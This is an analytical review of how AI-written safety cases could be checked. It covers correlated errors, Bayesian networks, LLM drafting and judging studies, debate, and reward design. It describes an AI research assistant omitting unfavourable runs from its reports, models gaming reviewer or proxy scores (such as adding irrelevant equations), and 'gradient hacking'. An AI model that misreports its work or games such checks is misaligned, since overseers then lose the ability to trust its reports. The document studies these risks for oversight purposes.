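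An eleventh study that relies on the same assumption wouldn't lower the 10%. Testing the assumption could, so a company with a fixed budget may do better to spend it on that test.

Bowkis and colleagues identify three sources of correlated errors. AI agents may share weights, training data and biases from the reward they were trained on. Human reviewers share biases with each other. Studies also share methods, assumptions and concepts, whoever writes them. Human research has correlated errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems to add more. They argue that this is likely but report no measurement of how correlated AI-written studies are.

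Some links between studies are easy to find, such as two papers using the same technique to examine a model's internal activity, but others don't show up when a reviewer compares studies two at a time. Suppose someone tosses two coins. Study 1 is wrong if the first coin lands heads, Study 2 is wrong if the second does, and Study 3 is wrong if the coins match. Each study is wrong half the time, and knowing whether one is wrong doesn't help predict whether another is. But all three are wrong whenever both coins land heads, which happens 25% of the time, compared with 12.5% if the studies were fully independent.

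Checking for such links gets much harder as the number of studies grows. Ten studies form 45 pairs, which a careful reviewer could check. A thousand studies form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. An AI system could write a thousand studies quickly. Two of them might share an assumption without citing each other or stating it in the same words.

The links can also change after the reviewer has checked them. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of "gradient hacking", in which a model deliberately influences how training changes it. Many papers might reasonably assume that current models can't do this. If the next model learns to, those papers' conclusions could all fail at once.

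### What a Bayesian network can model

Forecasters and safety engineers already have to combine correlated judgements, and Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing their methods. One is the Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain statement and arrows show which statements affect the probability of others. Each node has a table that gives its probability for every combination of true and false among the nodes that point to it.

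Suppose the assistant has in fact left out runs, and several audits look for them in the log. There is a 10% chance that the log is incomplete. An audit misses the problem 10% of the time if the log is complete, and always if it isn't. In the network, "the log is complete" has an arrow to each audit. A single audit misses the problem with probability $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 1 = 19\%$. For combinations of checks, the network gives these results:

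| Checks | Chance that all of them miss the problem |
|---|---|
| Three audits of the log, wrongly treated as independent | 0.7% |
| Three audits of the log | 10.1% |
| Four audits of the log | 10.01% |
| Two audits of the log and one independent check with a 19% miss rate | 2.1% |

The fourth audit adds almost nothing. Replacing the third audit with a check that doesn't use the log cuts the risk by about four fifths, even though that check, used alone, is no better than a single audit.

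The network also shows how much one audit's failure should reduce the reviewer's trust in the others. If she learns that one audit missed the problem, the chance that the log is incomplete rises from 10% to 53%. The chance that any given other audit missed it too rises from 19% to 57%, so she should not rely on any of the audits until someone has checked the log.

A network can also model the three studies and two coins, but only if somebody knows about the coins. This is the main limitation, because Bowkis and colleagues worry most about unknown links. The tables also grow quickly. A node that depends on ten yes-or-no statements needs probabilities for 1,024 combinations, and most of those would be guesses.

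### Condensing a body of research

Using fewer pieces of evidence leaves fewer links to find. The simplest approach would be to have an AI agent pick the most important papers from a large collection and base the safety case on those. Bowkis and colleagues point out that this replaces one problem with another, because the safety case then depends on the agent's judgement of which papers are important.

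They propose "compactification" instead. An agent would periodically produce a few completely new pieces of research meant to capture what the whole collection has taught. A separate agent would read only the new work and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers. Better predictions would earn a higher score, which developers could train agents to improve. Human reviewers would then have a small number of informative results to check.

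Bowkis and colleagues list this as an idea for future research and haven't tested it. It could reveal assumptions that many papers share. If a hundred papers reach their conclusions because of the same theory, the shortest way to help someone predict those conclusions may be to state the theory. A reviewer could then question the theory once instead of having to find it in each paper.

But the score measures agreement with the original papers, which may be wrong. If the theory is false, a summary that relies on it would still let the second agent predict all hundred conclusions. The summary might also leave the theory unstated. If both agents had the same training and take the theory for granted, the second agent can make the right predictions without reading about it. Using a predictor from another developer might help, although models from different developers can share assumptions too.

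An unweighted score would also bring back the problem of counting. In the safety case with 42 leaves, a summary saying only that every numerical check passed would let the second agent predict 40 of the 42 conclusions. The summary would score 95% despite leaving out the job records and the comprehension test. Weighting the conclusions by risk would prevent this, because the 40 about numbers would together carry 5% of the weight, while the one about missing runs would carry 45%.

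## How well language models and people write and review safety arguments

Checking the relevance of every proof and mapping every leaf to a hazard is slow, so a company whose AI system writes safety cases will be tempted to have AI systems review them too. Researchers have tested language models in both roles, but the models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier and are much weaker than current ones. The tests' main weakness is that most of them score how much a text resembles a good safety argument or a good review, and stronger models wouldn't fix that.

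### Filling in a template

Engineers often start a safety case from a *pattern*, a template based on earlier successful safety cases. A pattern for the research assistant might have the top claim "reports do not mislead engineers, because the company controls every hazard on the list", with one subclaim per hazard and a blank for the evidence.

*SmartGSN* (2024) describes an online tool for writing safety cases with a language model. The user chooses GPT-4o or GPT-4 Turbo and supplies facts about the system and a pattern in a formal notation. The model fills in the blanks in the pattern to generate a safety case, which the user can refine.

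A pattern makes omissions easier to see, because a hazard without evidence leaves a visible gap. But what the safety case covers depends on the list of hazards. If the list contains only numerical errors, the model will produce an argument tree that looks complete but covers only those errors.

### What a solver can find

Chen, Deng and Du, in *Trusta*, describe a tool that combines a language model with solvers, programs that search for values that make a set of formulas true. The model splits a claim into subclaims, and the user edits them. The model then drafts a formula for each claim, which the user can correct. Finally, a solver looks for a situation in which all the subclaims $F_1, \dots, F_n$ are true and the claim above them, $F$, is false:

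$$F_1 \wedge F_2 \wedge \dots \wedge F_n \wedge \neg F.$$

If no situation makes the subclaims true and the claim false, the subclaims guarantee the claim. Suppose the claim is that a system responds in under 2 seconds, and the subclaims are that processing takes less than 1 second and sending takes less than 0.5. The solver finds no counterexample. If the limit on sending is 1.5 seconds instead, it finds one in which processing takes 0.9 seconds and sending takes 1.4, for a total of 2.3.

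In their main demonstration, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to argue that a driverless warehouse vehicle stops safely when it meets an obstacle. It produced 23 subclaims and 13 items of evidence in under two minutes. These covered sensors, brakes and control software, but not the risk that goods on top of the vehicle could slide off if it braked too hard. A person had to add that hazard. Chen and colleagues think GPT-4 missed it because the top claim didn't mention goods.

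The omission could affect the design. Braking at 0.5 m/s² from its top speed of 1 metre per second, the vehicle stops in one metre. With a friction coefficient of 0.2, the goods stay in place as long as the vehicle brakes at less than about 2 m/s². An engineer who had read only the model's version might fit stronger brakes to shorten the stopping distance. At 3 m/s² the vehicle would stop in 17 centimetres, but the goods would start to slide.

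The solver did find a different gap. It reported that the subclaims didn't guarantee a stop in time, and gave a counterexample in which the vehicle's speed was −2. Nobody had stated that the speed must be positive. Once someone added that assumption, the tool reported "No Error".

The solver found a missing condition, but one that a vehicle driving forwards always meets. A person found the missing hazard, which the solver couldn't have done because it only compares claims that somebody has already written. An independent list of hazards might have included it.

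### Scoring drafts by their likeness to published ones

To measure how well the models write, Chen and colleagues took 57 fragments of published safety cases, had each model draft its own version, and scored each draft's similarity to the original with a commercial text-comparison service. Reworded text never scores 100 on this service, even if it means the same thing, so they translated each fragment into Chinese and back and used the translated version's score as the target. On average, GPT-3.5 reached 39% of the target, GPT-4 37% and PaLM 2 48%.

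The targets show how rough the measure is. Translating a text into Chinese and back should roughly preserve its meaning, but the scores ranged from 32 to 96.

Sixty people, half of them with a language model's help, then rebuilt some of the fragments. A task was complete once the text reached 80% of the target, and the program updated the score as they edited. People with a language model finished faster, and graduate students who had one came close to safety experts who didn't. The experiment measured how quickly people can reproduce a known argument, not whether they could write a sound new one.

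Chen and colleagues also list examples of how people improved the models' drafts, but one of these edits seems to have made the argument worse. To support the claim that the goods will not slide, the model had cited a friction coefficient of at least 0.5, which is more than enough at this vehicle's braking rate. This draft scored 72% of the target. The person instead wrote that the friction force the goods generate in braking is *greater* than the force the shelf can provide. That is backwards, because the goods slide when braking needs more friction than the shelf can supply. The score rose to 112%, presumably because the new sentence used more of the original's words.

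### What the NASA review found

The method of comparing drafts with published examples is common. Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, surveyed 14 works for NASA and found that eight of them included a study of whether the proposed use was effective. Six checked whether a model could reproduce arguments or defeaters that people had written, and four gave the model a quiz. (Some did both.)

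One quiz included questions on how many elements a goal structure has and whether a parent element can have several children. The answers are in online manuals, and knowing them is weak evidence that a model can argue that an aircraft is safe.

Graydon and Lehman object to the comparisons with human work because the examples came from papers published before the models' training data ended, so the models may have been repeating them. The examples were also small, academic ones that leave out much of what real certification requires, and it's unclear whether they were good ones to copy. Graydon and Lehman conclude that the studies "have not demonstrated efficacy".

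This isn't evidence that language models are bad at the task, since a badly designed test could miss real ability. Graydon and Lehman also argue that the models repeat patterns without regard for truth. That argument looks weaker now than in May 2025, because AI systems have since proved previously unproved theorems. But a proof assistant could confirm many of those results, and no such program exists for a whole safety argument.

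Graydon and Lehman also make an argument that applies however good the models are. When a language model writes the safety argument, the engineer's job changes from working out why the system is safe to supervising what the model writes, and nobody knows how well people do that. Working out why the system is safe is the hard part, and engineers who use the tool may be tempted to skip it. Graydon and Lehman suggest that any fair test should also include cheaper alternatives, such as giving engineers a checklist of common defeaters.

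In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, Bloomfield (2025) asks whether people produce good safety cases despite the struggle of writing them or because of it. If engineers come to understand their system through that struggle, a language model could write an equally good document and the company would still be worse off. Engineers currently have to justify using AI, but Bloomfield nevertheless expects the burden of proof to change, so that they may in future have to justify not using it.

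### Language models as judges

A company could let people write the safety case and use a language model to review it. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, tested this on four published cases in GSN, three about safety and one about security. They asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash to review each one against four criteria from the GSN standard:

- **Comprehension:** can a reader trace each claim to its evidence?
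- **Well-formedness:** does the diagram have structural errors, such as circular arguments or claims without support?
- **Expressive sufficiency:** is the argument complete and clear enough to understand?
- **Criticism and defeat:** are the premises enough to support the conclusion?

With three styles of prompt and five repetitions of each, this produced 960 reviews. One of the researchers then rated every review on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). DeepSeek-R1 did best overall, and these are its averages when the prompt included step-by-step instructions and a worked example:

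| Criterion | How informative the reviews were | How useful they were |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Well-formedness | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Expressive sufficiency | 1.25 | 3.0 |
| Criticism and defeat | 1.1 | 3.0 |

The reviews were most useful for finding structural errors. On criticism and defeat, the criterion that most directly concerns whether an argument works, they were almost perfectly informative but only moderately useful. "Informative" here means that the model explained its points concretely, whether or not they were worth making.

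Yu and colleagues had no correct reviews to compare the models' reviews with, but some of the diagrams contained known errors. The safety case for an infusion pump used the label G3 for two different goals, one about overdosing the patient and one about underdosing. Only the underdosing goal had supporting evidence. DeepSeek-R1 correctly pointed out that the overdosing goal had none, while Gemini wrongly criticised both. All four models missed some unsupported goals, which are among the easiest gaps in coverage to find because the diagram shows them.

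The models also disagreed with each other. Their average verdicts on the four cases look similar, mostly near the middle of the scale, but their agreement on individual cases was close to chance. It ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A company that used one of these models as its only judge could get a different verdict by switching to another.

These figures are imprecise because they come from only four cases. The test was also easier than real reviewing because the diagrams had at most 76 elements, whereas a safety case for air traffic control can run to more than 500 pages and cite nearly 400 documents. But it was harder in that the models didn't have the documents the diagrams cited, so they raised objections that an engineer with the full file could have dismissed.

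### Asking a model for doubts

A language model can also help a reviewer by proposing defeaters. Even if half of them are useless, she can discard those and use the rest.

Gohar and Lutz (2024), in *CoDefeater*, asked GPT-3.5 for defeaters to claims from two safety cases, one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams and one for a small drone's battery. People had already written 123 defeaters for these claims. The model fully matched more than half of them, partly matched more than a third, and missed 17, although it was given only one claim at a time and no other information about either system.

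Many of the missed defeaters challenged an assumption behind the claim. For example, one claim was that the collider's protection system responds correctly when a 10 MHz signal disappears. The human analysts asked whether that was the right signal to watch, but the model's output did not include this question. Such misses matter more than their small number suggests, because an argument can drift toward what is easy to check when its writer moves the hard part into an assumption. A newer model might well do better, especially if given a description of the system.

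When Gohar and Lutz asked for more doubts about the drone, the model produced five that they had overlooked and considered reasonable. One was that the drone might use up its battery dodging outside interference such as attacking birds, which does happen to drones. The model also produced repetitive or far-fetched doubts, such as budget cuts.

Graydon and Lehman wonder how much this adds to an ordinary safety analysis, because many published defeaters are things that can fail, such as a power supply, and engineers already have methods for listing those. The more valuable defeaters for an AI-written safety case are objections to its reasoning, such as a reviewer pointing out that the numbers can be correct even if runs are missing.

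### Grading the doubts automatically

If a language model proposes hundreds of defeaters, somebody has to decide which ones deserve attention. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) tried to automate this in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, using 172 defeaters that GPT-4 had written about the collider and a car's adaptive cruise control. Two people had already rated each defeater from 0 to 2 on what the flaw was, where it was, and why it mattered.

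The two people often disagreed. For the cruise control, they gave the same rating for "why" to 42 of 75 defeaters, or 56%. That sounds reasonable until one allows for chance. Both of them gave top marks to most defeaters, so they would have agreed on about 57% even if their ratings were unrelated. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the chance agreement $p_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} \approx \frac{0.56 - 0.57}{1 - 0.57} \approx -0.02.$$

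The highest kappa on any of the ratings was 0.44, so experts may see the same doubt and disagree about whether it comes with a good reason. This makes it hard to say what an automated grader should aim for.

Rohlinger and colleagues trained their grader mostly on defeaters that the two people had rated alike, then tested it on 92 that the two had rated differently. They report an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.84, which seems to count the grader as right if it agrees with either person. When compared with one person at a time, the grader scored between 0.43 and 0.69.

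The 0.84 is less impressive than it looks, because the grader gave top marks in 169 of its 184 "what" and "why" ratings, while the two people gave top marks in 102 and 125. The people's published ratings imply that at least one of them gave top marks in about 93% of cases, so a program that always gave top marks would agree with at least one person about that often.

The grader also measures "relevance", defined as the similarity between the text of a defeater and the text of the safety case. For C1, the doubt "a number in the report may not match the log" would probably score well because it repeats the claim's words. The doubt "Did anything run on another machine?" would probably score worse, although it points to a much larger risk. "Completeness" means that the defeater has some text under each heading.

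None of the three studies of reviewing tested relevance to the top claim. Yu and colleagues' criterion on criticism and defeat includes relevance and coverage, but each model gave a single rating for the whole criterion. Gohar and Lutz came closest to testing coverage by counting how many known doubts the model found. But they gave every doubt equal weight, so a model that found all the minor ones and missed the worst would have scored well.

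### An equation that means nothing

People have their own weaknesses as reviewers, and one of them concerns mathematics. Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to rate the quality of research from two published abstracts, one about how islanders share food and the other about how a criminal record affects job applications. He added a sentence to one of the two, chosen at random, stating that a mathematical model "is developed to describe sequential effects", together with the equation

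$$T_{PP} = T_0 - fT_0d_f^2 - fT_Pd_f.$$

The sentence came from an unrelated paper about reaction times. Neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything that the symbols could stand for. On a scale from 0 to 100, the abstract with the equation nevertheless got a higher average rating:

| Field of the reader's degree | Readers | Average advantage of the abstract with the equation |
|---|---|---|
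| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

Experience in reading research didn't protect people from the effect, which was at least as strong among those who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100.

The experiment was small, and its participants were online workers paid 50 cents for about five minutes of reading. Safety reviewers have more time and more reason to be careful. They are also likely to be engineers, and participants with technical degrees showed no such bias. But executives and officials read safety cases too, and many of them don't have technical degrees.

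The result may be too reassuring, even for engineers. A trained reader can notice that Eriksson's equation is nonsense, but a proof that every number in a report matches the log makes sense, so the reader has to notice that it has little bearing on the top claim. A 2008 study by Weisberg and colleagues, which Eriksson describes, is closer to this situation. Adding irrelevant neuroscience to explanations of psychology made them more satisfying to non-experts, but neuroscientists rated them no higher, and sometimes lower. Experts may therefore be able to discount irrelevant material within their own field, but a mixed argument draws on several fields, and few reviewers know them all.

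Both experiments tested human readers, so they leave open whether formal-looking text also sways language models that act as judges.

### Letting two models argue

A company could have two models debate in front of the reviewer instead of asking one model for a verdict. The 2025 safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues uses debate to train its research agent, but the same procedure could help someone check a single claim.

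Suppose the claim is that a test on a small model shows the harmful-answer filter will work on the company's main model. One debater splits it into three subclaims: the filter worked on the small model, the main model gives the same kinds of harmful answer, and the filter affects both models in the same way. The other debater judges these to be 99%, 80% and 30% likely. They disagree most about the last subclaim, so they split it again, and keep splitting until they reach a question small enough for a person to answer.

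Debate is attractive because the reviewer has very little to read. If each claim splits into ten and the debate goes three levels down, she answers only one of the 1,000 questions at the bottom. The debate could end at any of them, so a debater risks losing wherever it makes a claim it can't support.

Debate should work well for C2, the subclaim that a report leaves out no unfavourable run. A debater who doubts C2 can point to a particular run in the log, and the reviewer can check whether the report includes it. That check takes a minute, even though finding the missing run may take hours. Debate could therefore uncover omissions that a reviewer would never find by reading the report alone, provided that at least one debater knows about them.

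Relevance is harder to judge, which is partly why Bowkis and colleagues doubt debate. If a reviewer wants to know how much an experiment on a small model shows about a large one, the debaters can split this into whether the two models learned in similar ways, whether the test questions resemble real ones, and how much any differences matter. These are still questions about relevance, and experts may disagree about them as much as about the original. People can split a long sum until they reach additions that anyone can check, but questions about relevance may never become that simple.

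Debate can make things worse if reviewers tend to make the same mistake. Suppose the small result doesn't carry over to the large model, but 60% of reviewers believe it does. A debater who argues for the wrong answer then wins 60% of the debates, and training on the outcomes will favour that answer. The safety case sketch has the same weakness, because its bound on mistakes assumes reliable human input.

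Debate can still help a reviewer judge relevance. Even if the debaters can't settle a question, they may show her which assumption the answer depends on, and she can record that assumption as a defeater instead of guessing. This helps only if she is free to leave the question open. If the procedure requires her to choose a winner every time, her guess becomes part of the reward.

### When a reviewer's score becomes the reward

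A reviewer's weakness that hardly matters in a single review can have a large effect in training. Suppose a company trains a model to write safety cases by showing reviewers pairs of them and rewarding whichever the reviewers prefer. If the reviewers are like Eriksson's participants, an irrelevant equation raises their rating by 4.7 points on average, with a standard deviation of 21. Assuming the differences follow a normal distribution, reviewers would prefer the version with the equation about 59% of the time.

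Nobody would notice this in one review, or even in ten. But in 10,000 comparisons, the versions with equations would win about 5,900 times and lose about 4,100, so the author would learn to add equations even though no reviewer decided to reward them. With reviewers like the technically trained participants, adding an equation would make no difference or slightly lower the chance of winning, so it matters a good deal whose scores the company uses.

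People can't score millions of drafts, so developers often train another model to predict the reviewers' scores and use its predictions as the reward. The author can then exploit the predictor's mistakes as well as the reviewers'. Most of the measures in the studies above would be easy to exploit in this way:

| Score used as the reward | How an author could raise it without improving the argument |
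|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' similarity to published safety cases | Reuse their wording |
| Yu and colleagues' rating for informative reviews | Describe minor problems in great detail |
| Rohlinger and colleagues' "relevance" | Repeat the words of the claim |
| Rohlinger and colleagues' "completeness" | Write something under every heading |

The researchers didn't propose these scores as training rewards, and nobody has shown that a model would exploit them in exactly these ways. But participants in the Trusta experiment edited their text until a similarity score was high enough, and at least one published edit raised the score by getting the physics wrong.

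A reward can also fail by being too generous. Rohlinger and colleagues' grader gave top marks 92% of the time, so a model trained on its grades would have almost nothing to learn from. A stricter grader would give the model more to learn from, but the grader's errors would also affect the model more. Using several models as judges doesn't necessarily help. If they agree no better than chance, their average is mostly noise, and if they agree because they had similar training, they may all have the same bias.

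A better reward would depend on the risk. For example, the company could have people plant omissions in old reports and reward a reviewing model for each one it finds, with larger rewards for omissions that could cause more harm. The model would still learn to look mainly for the kinds of omission that people had thought to plant, but it couldn't raise its score just by writing more fluently.

### The search for a direct experiment

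None of the studies of drafting or reviewing trained a model to write safety cases and then measured whether the cases became less relevant or covered less. Yan and colleagues came closer when they rewarded models for specifications that a verifier accepts, but their experiment concerned short programs.

A brief literature search found no experiment that directly measures this drift in AI-written safety cases. It returned four works on drafting safety cases and grading defeaters, including Rohlinger and colleagues' study. The search was too small to establish that nobody has run such an experiment.
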